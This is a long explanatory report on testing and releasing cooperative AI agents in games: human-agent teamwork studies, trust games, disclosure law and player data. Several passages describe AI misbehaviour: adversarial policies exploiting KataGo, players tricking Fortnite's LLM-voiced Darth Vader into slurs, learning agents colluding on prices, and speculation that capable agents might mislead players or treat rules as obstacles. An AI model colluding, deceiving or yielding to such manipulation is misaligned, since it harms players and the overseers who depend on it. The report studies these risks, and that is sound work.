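*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) recruited 20 participants from a local student community and reports that its agent beat the others in four of five kitchens and lost in the hardest. With 20 people playing both agents in a comparison, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points. It can therefore establish a large advantage, but a narrow win or loss in one kitchen may be due to chance.

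Testing more agents also increases the chance of a false positive. If the developer compares a new agent with five rivals and wants to claim a win over any one of them, a simple correction is to allow each comparison only a 1% error rate, which raises the number of people needed from 71 to about 105. Simmons and colleagues plan no correction because they will claim success only if their agent beats all three rivals. That rule is sound, but it makes success harder. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage and the three were independent, all three would succeed only 51% of the time.

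### What the score leaves out

In the demonstration by McDonald and Gonzalez, people played 20 games of Overcooked in Cramped Room. After exclusions, 23 had played with an agent trained by self-play and 36 had played in pairs. The agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a game with a copy of itself, far more than with people. Pairs of people improved steadily over the 20 games, but the scores of human-agent pairs stayed about the same.

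The researchers also counted who delivered each dish. Over time, people delivered more and the agent fewer, though the total hardly changed. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people kept learning, but their improvement didn't show in the score because the agent could do most of the work alone. People also seemed to prefer delivering dishes to loading onions. The bonus may have encouraged this, if participants thought it depended on their own deliveries.

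Counting deliveries is a crude measure of contributions because it gives no credit for fetching the onions or the plate. It also doesn't show whether the person raised the total. Suppose an agent delivers five dishes a game with an idle partner, and the pair still delivers five when a person takes part. The person has added nothing to the score, even if they delivered three of the dishes. A developer should therefore also test the agent with an idle partner and measure how much the score rises when a person takes part.

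A high score doesn't guarantee that people will find an agent easy to work with. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), each participant played with three agents without being told their names. The paper's own agent had both the highest score and the highest rating for coordination. GOAT scored higher than GAMMA, 370 against 356, but people rated its coordination lower, 3.3 against 3.7. Both gaps are small.

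McKee and colleagues tested what makes people prefer one agent to another in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. A player gains one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two of the four agents had learned to maximise only their own reward, and two had learned to give both players' rewards equal weight. One agent of each kind made a random move half the time.

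Across three studies, 501 people rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed. In the first study, these ratings explained about 44% of the variation in people's preferences, compared with 36% for their scores. In the third study, each person played one game and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone. A one-unit rise in rated warmth roughly doubled the odds of choosing the agent, and the ratings again predicted the choice better than the score did.

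In the first two studies, people preferred agents that seemed less competent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. One likely reason is that a skilful selfish player takes more of your coins. In the third study, competence had no clear effect. These results probably don't carry over to Overcooked, where a clumsy partner loses points for both players. The ratings also had an advantage over the score in predicting preferences, because the same person gave the ratings and the preference within minutes, and general enjoyment or annoyance could have affected both. But people's choices in the third study affected their pay, which makes those choices better evidence than a preference on a questionnaire.

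### Measuring cooperation with a questionnaire

Many researchers write their own survey questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two standard questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how capable and cooperative the partner seemed, with items such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale has three items each on the team, the partner and the respondent's own contribution. People answer on a six-point scale.

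The researchers validated the scales with 409 people in three studies. In one, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. In another, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. The third tested only the cooperativity scale, with 133 electric-car drivers who used Tesla's trip planner.

Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of answers that vary together, supported treating cooperativity as a single quality. One of the 15 original items fitted poorly, so the researchers dropped it. They then measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha. If k items have similar variances and an average correlation r with one another, it is approximately

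$$\alpha=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For the remaining 14 items, alpha averaged 0.93, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.49. For the three items about the respondent's own contribution, alpha averaged 0.55. Alpha rises with the number of items, but 0.55 is poor even for a three-item scale, because three items with the same average correlation as the other 14 would reach 0.74.

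Attig and colleagues also checked whether the cooperativity scale correlated with other measures as expected. It correlated most strongly with perceived competence, at 0.74. The researchers had expected weak correlations with warmth and usefulness, but these were also substantial, at 0.57 and 0.53. The scale may therefore partly measure whether people liked their partner in general.

The Hanabi study tested whether the scales could distinguish good partners from bad ones.

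| Hanabi partner | Perceived cooperativity | Teaming overall | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, so its low rating is not evidence about learned agents in general. Participants found out whether each partner was human after playing but before rating it. Their opinions about AI might therefore explain the small gap in ratings between the person and the rule-based agent, but not the large gap between the two agents. Participants rated their own contribution about the same with every partner, so developers should not use those ratings to measure the agent.

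The researchers have not yet tested whether either scale predicts how well a team performs, and all their sessions were short. For now, the cooperativity scale is a reasonable addition to a study that also records scores, contributions and whether people choose to play again.

### Does the agent seem human?

One test of human-likeness is to show judges a recording of a person and one of an agent, and ask them to pick the person. If they can't tell the difference, they will be right about half the time. But a result of 52 correct out of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the two are indistinguishable. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 independent judgements. Watching is also an easier test for the agent to pass than playing, because a judge who is only watching can't step into the agent's path to see how it reacts.

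Another approach is to compare the agent's behaviour with that of many players. Averages alone can mislead. Suppose that half of all players hold a button for 200 milliseconds and half for 400, while every agent holds it for 300. The averages match, but no agent plays like any person. Simmons and colleagues used a measure called energy distance, which detects such differences:

$$\mathcal E(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb E|X-Y|-\mathbb E|X-X'|-\mathbb E|Y-Y'|$$

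Here X and X′ are two randomly chosen people, and Y and Y′ are two randomly chosen agents. In the button example, the distance is 2 × 100 − 100 − 0 = 100. The distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. Across 22 features of Lunar Lander play, the distance from people was 4.1 for the slow-reacting agents and 7.4 for the unconstrained ones. Two random halves of the human group were 1.2 apart on average, so even the more human-like agents were easy to distinguish from people.

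In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) compared styles of play in Microsoft's game Bleeding Edge. They analysed about 100,000 human games and trained an agent by behaviour cloning. They then looked for situations where a player had two options, such as attacking a nearby healthy enemy or running away. They measured how often players chose each option to compare people and agents on fighting or fleeing, exploring or going straight for a goal, and playing alone or with allies.

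People playing a character called Daemon varied widely in how readily they fought, while the agent ran away in nearly all its games. People spent about 56% of their time playing with allies, while the agent spent about 70% of its time playing alone. Scores did not explain the differences in style within either group, so a test based only on scores would have missed them.

The comparison exaggerates how uniform the agent was. Its 116 "AI players" were 116 one-minute games by the same network, while the human group was 123 different people. One person's repeated games might also look alike, though people sometimes change style. Of 23 people who had often played two particular characters, 11 switched between fighting and fleeing when they changed character.

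Acting like a human can help an agent's teammates when it makes the agent easier to predict. The rule-based Hanabi agent, whose rules came from human play, earned ratings close to a person's. But people also make mistakes. When playing Lunar Lander alone, they averaged 77 points, while the slow-reacting agents averaged 109 and the unconstrained ones 286. In the corridor, an agent that perfectly imitates the average person does worse with people than one that always keeps left. A Bleeding Edge agent that matched the human average would play alone 44% of the time, perhaps when its allies needed help.

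### Results that should stop a release

A developer should hold back a cooperative agent if tests with people produce any of these results:

- People score no higher with the agent than with the scripted character it would replace.
- The agent's advantage disappears when it has to act at human speed.
- The advantage depends on excluding people who stood idle or got in the way.
- The team scores well, but no better than the agent does with an idle partner.
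- Many people would rather play alone than play with the agent again.
- The average is good, but beginners do clearly worse than they would without the agent.
- The version due for release is not one that people have tested.

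## What goes wrong when trained agents and people play together

An agent can make a team worse even if it plays better than the person it replaces. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, found this in Dash and Dine, a minigame in Nintendo's Super Mario Party that resembles Overcooked. Players have one minute to fetch a recipe's ingredients while avoiding running into each other.

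### Stronger players, weaker teams

Kogut's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) describes the experiment. People first played alone so the researchers could measure their skill. They then formed 110 two-person teams and played 12 rounds, with two teams sharing each screen. After the sixth round, the game's built-in automated player replaced one member of some teams. This player was not a learned agent, so the experiment is evidence about automated teammates in general.

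Playing alone, the automated player collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people did better. But in the first round after the change, teams with an automated member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had stayed together. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last.

Even in that last round, the mixed teams only matched the unchanged teams. If two players' solo totals simply added up, the automated player should have raised a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9, or by about 9%.

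Poor coordination explains part of the loss. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people with an automated teammate found it harder to anticipate one another's movements and bumped into each other more. They also trusted the automated player less after playing with it. Although the whole team shared any bonus, 84% said they preferred their human teammates.

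All-human teams that shared a screen with a mixed team also did worse in the first round after the change, even though their members had kept their partners. They accounted for as much of the combined loss as the mixed teams did. Performance fell most among weaker players, while the most skilled teams collected slightly more with an automated member. That last result is less certain, because the researchers divided only 55 groups of four (110 teams) among several conditions.

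Any new teammate might disrupt a team for a few rounds, so Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut planned to give a third of the teams a new human member (*Pre-Analysis Plan*, 2019). When the interviewer raised this objection, Kogut replied that only the automated player had disrupted the neighbouring team as well, but he gave no figures for teams with a new human member. Those figures would show how much of the 8% was due to automation.

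The problem can appear even when the AI and the people are equally skilled. Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) reports on a University of Newcastle study that used a game like Pong and an AI player matched to the human players' skill. Pairs of people still beat mixed pairs, apparently because people adjusted better to what their partner was doing.

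Kogut recommends pairing automated players with the most skilled people first. That advice suits an employer better than a game studio, which may want automated teammates mainly for beginners. A studio could instead let players practise with an agent before a match that counts, then keep them with the same agent afterwards. If players get a new agent with different habits every match, they may face the difficulties of the first round each time. Training agents can also help with collisions, as it did for the Overcooked agents that practised in many kitchens.

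### When the agent can do the work

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report that people put in less effort after the automated player joined. A short calculation shows why this can be a sensible choice for the person and still harm the team. Suppose either player can finish a dish. The agent succeeds with probability q and the person with probability e, which depends on how hard they try. If the dish is worth 0.8 to the person and effort costs them e²/2, they choose e to maximise

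$$0.8\,\big[1-(1-q)(1-e)\big]-\frac{e^2}{2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e^{*}=0.8\,(1-q)$$

With no agent, the person finishes 80% of the dishes. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the person's own success rate falls to 40% and the team's to 70%. The team does better than the person alone only if the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time. But the person is happier with any agent than with none, because they value the saved effort more than the lost dishes, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal that the team was doing worse.

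The result reverses if the dish needs both players. The team then succeeds with probability qe, and the person's best choice is e = 0.8q, so it is worth trying harder with a better agent. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, neither chef can make soup alone, so a person can't leave the work to the agent.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a fuller model of the same conflict and tests it outside games, with 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters who received better AI recommendations judged the applications less accurately than those who received worse ones, because they spent less effort checking. Knowledge at Wharton describes an economic model in which a manager can't observe each worker's effort exactly. In that model, replacing one of two workers with a machine can make the other more expensive to motivate, so automation may not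 be profitable.

The evidence from games is weaker. The Super Mario plan measured effort with a questionnaire, and people who keep bumping into a teammate will collect less even if they try just as hard. The recovery over six rounds suggests that much of the initial loss came from poor coordination, since people who had given up would have had no reason to improve. Learned agents also reduce their effort. Carroll and colleagues had to change how they trained their agents because those paired with a competent clone left the cooking to it.

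A designer can measure this temptation with the idle-partner test and reduce it by giving each player a task that only that player can do.

### People who take advantage of an agent

People may also work against an agent that cooperates with them. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played short games for money with either an anonymous person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, leaving both with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

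*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games in Japan with the same instructions and compared the results with the earlier American ones. The table gives the share of people who cooperated.

| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
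| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

In the American results, people expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, so distrust probably doesn't explain the difference. They cooperated less with the AI mainly when betraying a cooperative partner earned more points than cooperating. In Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. Cooperation with the AI was not significantly lower in that game, so a wish to beat the machine can't explain much of the difference in the others.

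In Japan, cooperation with the AI was not significantly below cooperation with people in either game. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Japanese second players cooperated 10 points less with the AI than with people, so there may have been a small amount of exploitation that a study of this size could miss. But the difference between the countries in that role was large and statistically significant.

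The AI in these experiments did not learn. An agent that trained on the same games to maximise its own points would find trusting the second player worthwhile only if

$$70\,p>30,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\tfrac37\approx 43\%$$

where p is the chance that the second player cooperates. With the American players, p was 34%, so the agent would learn to stop at once, and both sides would get 30 points where they could have had 70. With the Japanese players, p was 56%, so it would learn to trust them. Exploitation can therefore harm more than the agent's score, because it can train later versions to treat everyone worse. If the agent acts for somebody, such as an absent player, that person loses as well.

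Exploitation may not be the whole explanation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a later study, found that in all five games it tested, people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs. One was a coordination game, where players gain by matching each other, so greed is an unlikely reason and uncertainty about what the model would do seems more plausible.

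People cooperated much more with a model when they could talk to it in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026). In the study, 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to the model, in 84% when they chatted once before each game, and in 85% when they chatted before every round. With the same chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the model, but this gap was borderline statistically significant and faded in the later games.

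The model almost never betrayed a partner first, but it retaliated for longer than people did. In a repeated game against such a partner, betrayal often leaves even a selfish player worse off, unlike in the single-round games of Karpus and colleagues. The experiment also had no group of people who played each other without talking. It shows that cooperation with an AI can reach the human level, but not whether talking removed a bias against machines or these players never had one.

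Designing agents to always cooperate may be a mistake. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each with a new partner and a short exchange of messages. They knew whether each partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated as much with agents designed to be fair as with other people, but significantly less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

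The fair agents weighed both players' interests, slightly favoured their own, and occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. People cooperated most with these agents. This doesn't show that broken promises help, because the fair agents also differed from the others in what they said and in how intelligent they seemed. A studio that trained its agents to break promises would also reopen the dispute about deception that began with Cicero. Crandall's program suggests that agents could discourage exploitation more defensibly by keeping every promise and punishing a partner who breaks one.

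### Weaknesses in strong opponents

People can exploit an opponent's ignorance as well as its goodwill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays better than any human. They won more than 97% of their games against it. The adversaries were not good at Go, but they led KataGo into an unusual kind of position in which it made serious mistakes. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

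Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so the theory of equilibrium gives a direct measure of how bad this is. A policy's exploitability is the distance between the value of the game and what the policy earns against its worst possible opponent:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v-\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)$$

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, the game's value, v, is 0.5. KataGo wins only 3% of its games against one adversary, so its exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. It can still beat every person who plays normally. The weakness remained because KataGo learned by self-play, and its copies rarely led each other into the positions that the adversary exploits.

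KataGo's developers responded by adding the dangerous positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written examples, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variations. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the strengthened program with newly trained adversaries. One beat the best KataGo network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated weakness. This attack worked less well than the original type when KataGo searched further ahead, but human experts could repeat it too.

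The defence therefore addressed particular weaknesses but didn't make the program safe against new ones. A failed search for an adversary doesn't prove that none exists, because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In a commercial game, exploits mostly harm other players, since once someone posts a trick online, anyone who uses it can climb a ranking that includes the agent. A studio can train its own adversaries before release, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters, but it should also be ready to replace the agent quickly.

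### Bots in a group

The unpredictability that makes an agent hard to work with can also help a group. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment with 4,000 people in networks of 20 players. Each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' and could see only those neighbours' choices. In some networks, three players were simple bots. When the bots were in central positions and chose at random 10% of the time, the median time to a solution fell by more than half.

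A random choice can help players resolve a clash. Suppose four players stand in a line with the colours red, green, green, red. The two in the middle clash, but if either changes colour, they clash with the player at the end instead. The players at the ends have no clash, so a bot there would never change colour if it always made the best immediate choice. But if a bot at the left end switches to green by chance, the player beside it has green on both sides and will change to red. The colours are then green, red, green, red, and no players clash.

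Shirado and Christakis reported in 2020 that bots could also raise cooperation in groups by changing who was connected to whom. The bots in these experiments changed how people dealt with one another. As Karpus and colleagues point out, such results don't mean that people will cooperate with a machine one to one.

That influence can also be harmful. In 2023, Shirado and Christakis, with Shunichi Kasahara, had 150 pairs of people remotely drive small robotic cars towards each other, so that one driver in each pair had to give way. Automatic braking made people more willing to let the other driver through. Automatic steering, which swerved to avoid a collision, stopped people from taking turns. Drivers with automatic steering mostly acted in their own interest and rarely talked to each other, though they could, and they kept behaving this way after the researchers switched the steering off.

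This probably happened because the steering took over the decision people had been using to show goodwill. If a car swerves by itself, its driver hasn't done a favour for the other person, who then has nothing to repay. A game could have the same problem if an agent automatically shared out loot or revived fallen teammates. The agent could instead point out that a teammate is short of ammunition and let the player decide whether to share.

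*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* examined whether playing with bots affects how people later treat each other. In its first phase, people played repeated rounds with a programmed partner. They became more cooperative with partners that copied their previous move or always cooperated than with one that chose at random. They became less cooperative with one that always betrayed them. A selfish opponent might therefore make players less friendly to whoever they meet next, so a studio should also look at how people treat each other after playing with its agent.

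### Darth Vader's language

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a speaking Darth Vader to its online shooter Fortnite. The character's voice was an AI imitation of the late James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the Star Wars films. Players soon got the character to swear and use slurs, and clips of it insulting the Spanish language spread on social media.

PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* says that players tricked the character into these statements and that Epic issued a fix. According to Epicflix's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Against Epic Games* (2025), the character ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with a voice model from ElevenLabs, and the fix came within 30 minutes. Players had already recorded the statements by then.

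In this case, people led an agent into bad conduct during a conversation. An agent can also pick up bad habits in training, from people or from its reward. Cicero needed a filter for toxic messages because it had learned to write from real players. Sophy crashed into its rivals on purpose before Sony changed its reward.

A talking character needs a filter between the language model and the voice, but filtering conflicts with the streaming that lets the character reply quickly. If the voice starts after the model's first ten tokens, the filter has to approve the beginning of a sentence before it can see the end. Waiting for the whole sentence is safer but slower. A studio should also have hostile testers test the character before release, since ordinary testers may never try to make it swear.

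On 19 May, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs performers under union terms. In its statement, the union objects that the company replaced the work of actors, including those who had imitated Vader in earlier games, without telling the union or negotiating terms. LeBlanc (2025), in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games*, notes that the use of AI for the voice was not in itself the reason for the complaint. The union's statement supports the right of performers and their estates to control digital copies of their voices.

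*SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, also describes the dispute as procedural. The union wanted notice and negotiation before release. Permission from Jones's side would not address the complaint, which concerns the actors who might otherwise have had the job, and a filter wouldn't help them either.

Epic has since expanded the technology. An April 2026 update to Carcasole's article *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* describes Conversations, an experimental feature that lets people who build their own Fortnite worlds add talking characters. Epic can't test every character other people write as thoroughly as it could test one Darth Vader, so its general safeguards matter more.

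### Collusion and more capable agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues sort the ways groups of AI systems can fail into three kinds. Miscoordination is failure to work together despite shared goals, conflict is failure to cooperate when goals differ, and collusion is cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. The scheme covers how AI systems deal with one another, so it doesn't include Darth Vader's swearing, which involved only one agent and a player.

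Experiments with human players have documented miscoordination in Overcooked and Super Mario Party, as well as a mild kind of conflict in which people exploit agents for money. The evidence for collusion against players still comes mostly from theory and simulation.

Suppose two trained agents run shops in a virtual town, and each tries to maximise its own takings. If both charge high prices, they each earn 30 a day, and if both charge low prices, they each earn 17. If one undercuts the other, it earns 37 and the other earns nothing. These payoffs come from the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, with high prices in place of cooperation and low prices in place of betrayal. If each shop responds to one day of undercutting by charging low prices for good, high prices can last for the same reason that cooperation lasts in a repeated game. With these payoffs, that requires at least a 35% chance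 that trading continues for another day. Two shopkeepers who expect to be neighbours for long can therefore keep the prices players pay high without communicating.

Learning agents can find such arrangements. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner in which simple reinforcement learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. They sustained cooperation, often through strategies that people hardly ever use, although they cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. In a market, that cooperation would be collusion. The simulation had no customers who could shop elsewhere or complain, so we can't infer from it how often agents would collude in a game.

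A studio could test for collusion between shopkeepers by replacing one with a program that always charges slightly less than the others. A shopkeeper that is competing should lower its price and keep it low. If a shopkeeper instead starts a short price war and then returns to the old price, it may have learned to punish undercutting.

Much less is known about agents that can plan over weeks and talk to each other privately. Such agents might agree to mislead a player, or treat a game's rules as obstacles. Safety proposals by Ngo and by Critch and Krueger discuss related problems. The Super Mario player could only run around and collect food, and the Go programs could only place stones. Their failures are evidence that strong play doesn't guarantee good teamwork or robustness, but they provide little evidence about what goals a more capable agent would have.

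## Disclosure, player data and law when an agent is released

People may treat a partner differently once they know it is a machine, as the American players did when they exploited an AI in Karpus and colleagues' games. A studio could avoid this by giving its agent a human-sounding name and not disclosing that it is an AI, but the law now limits this.

### Whether to tell players

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, measured how much disclosure reduces cooperation. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner. Half played with another person and half with S++, the learning program that Crandall's S# builds on. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was human and told the rest the opposite. This let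 them separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the player's belief.

Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with another person. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed was a bot, even when the partner was a person. Disclosure lowered cooperation with the program by about ten percentage points, which cancelled its advantage. The belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did from the second round on, even after the partner had cooperated. Neither 50 rounds of experience nor advice removed the bias. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot as human, and these people behaved much like those who hadn't heard this.

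The players couldn't talk to their partners. In Anwar and Georgalos's later games, people who could chat with a language model cooperated with it about as much as with a person, so disclosure may reduce cooperation less when the agent can talk.

Researchers may also keep an agent anonymous so that people play against it as they normally would. DeepMind wanted AlphaStar's ladder games to be as close as possible to ordinary ones. Opponents who recognised it might have tried tricks they would never use on a person, and its rank would then have reflected how people play against a famous AI rather than how they normally play.

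The argument against anonymity is that people are entitled to decide whether they deal with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept this but point out that an agent can't ask a player for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, though they concede that hidden bots are harder to justify. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), would prefer a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

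AlphaStar's opt-in was a policy of this kind. It was reasonable because an unwitting opponent risked little more than a lost game, but the same policy would be much harder to defend for a character that players confide in. An opt-in can also skew a study's results, because the players who agree may not be typical.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50(5), they must learn this clearly and no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances, or to certain systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

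Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk class. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but not the one for transparency. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on 20 July. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission intends them to shape enforcement by national authorities.

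Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a studio needn't add a notice to a talking dragon in a single-player game, which is obviously not a person, but it does need to disclose that a learned opponent with an ordinary username on an online ladder is an AI. An opt-in like AlphaStar's tells players that they might meet an AI but not when they have met one, which probably wouldn't be enough for a commercial game. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which might cover a laboratory's experiment but not a studio's product test on live servers. It also doesn't cover programs that only follow rules people wrote, so a hand-written bot can pose as a player without breaching Article 50.

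California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that converse in natural language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot isn't human, and by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring at-risk users to crisis services.

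The law exempts a video game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, [or] sexually explicit conduct" or keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. This is hard to guarantee with a language model. A developer can instruct a character to refuse, but players talked Fortnite's Darth Vader into swearing, and the law doesn't specify whether a character they can trick still qualifies. The law's duties apply to a character outside the exemption only if it also meets the definition of a companion chatbot, which most enemies and shopkeepers wouldn't.

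Ella, the PUBG teammate, shows the drawback of this restriction. PCGamesN's reviewer complained that she refused to talk about recipes, places to visit or anything else outside the game, and missed the chat about football that human teammates provide. The exemption calls for such refusals, whether or not Krafton had California in mind. The duties may also change. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) records a bill to amend the law's section on disclosure and safeguards, which an Assembly committee approved by 12 votes to 1 on 1 July 2026 and sent to the Appropriations Committee.

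China's interim measures on anthropomorphic interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 2 covers AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistants, education and some other services that don't involve such interaction. It doesn't mention games in either group.

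China's measures ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors, and they cover a game character only if it offers continuing emotional interaction. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* applied a similar test to virtual pets under the earlier draft. The measures therefore probably cover a virtual girlfriend but not a merchant who haggles. It is unclear whether they cover a squadmate who remembers the player and asks about their day. 董 and 汪 (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, propose adding a list of examples to the general definition, which would help with such cases. Inven Global's *China Announces Total Ban on 'Emotional Exchange' with AI* has the wrong headline, and it says the measures cover "smart NPCs", meaning AI characters in games, which goes too far if it means all of them.

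The table shows how the three sets of rules probably apply to different learned characters.

| Character | EU, Article 50(1) | California, SB 243 | China, interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent opponent with a human-sounding name | Disclose | Not covered | Not covered |
| Squadmate who talks only about the match | Disclose unless obvious | Exempt | Probably not covered |
| Companion who remembers the player and discusses personal problems | Disclose unless obvious | Covered | Covered |

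The penalties differ too. The EU can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines under the Chinese measures at no more than about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a successful game far more. The firm thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

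### What players agreed to

Microsoft trained Muse on matches from Bleeding Edge. According to Microsoft's researchers, when players first logged in they accepted a licence agreement that covered the recording. The researchers also say that an ethics board approved the research and that they removed the players' Xbox identifiers. The agreement gave Microsoft permission, but it doesn't show that players expected their matches to train a model that could generate the game. Asking each player again would have made their consent clearer, but those who had stopped playing might not have answered.

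Removing account names gives much less protection in virtual reality. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a headset game about slicing blocks in time with music. The players had installed BeatLeader, an add-on that publishes their scores with recordings of their head and hand movements so that others can check the scores are genuine.

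For each slice, the researchers took the second of movement before it and the second after. They summarised each second in 105 numbers, such as the highest position of the head and the average angle of each hand. Another 22 numbers described the block and the cut, for 232 in total. The researchers then trained decision-tree models to recognise each player from 150 slices, or about five minutes of movement. They tested the models on separate sessions, almost always from other days.

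A single model for all the players would have needed nearly 4 terabytes of memory. The researchers therefore divided the players among ten models, then shuffled them and divided them among ten more. If $p_1(u)$ and $p_2(u)$ are the probabilities that the two sets of models give to player u, the combined guess is

$$\hat u=\arg\max_u\,\big[\log p_1(u)+\log p_2(u)\big]$$

The two sets usually both identify the right player but make different mistakes, so a wrong name rarely scores well in both. Five more models separated players whom the first twenty tended to confuse.

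| Movement observed | Players identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 73% |
| 1 minute | 93% |
| 100 seconds | 94% |

Distinguishing 55,541 people takes about 15.8 bits of information (log₂ 55,541). The eight most useful measurements, which mostly reflect height and arm length, provide about 12 bits, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. Most of the rest must come from how people move. A studio that rescaled every player to the same height would hide only part of what identifies them.

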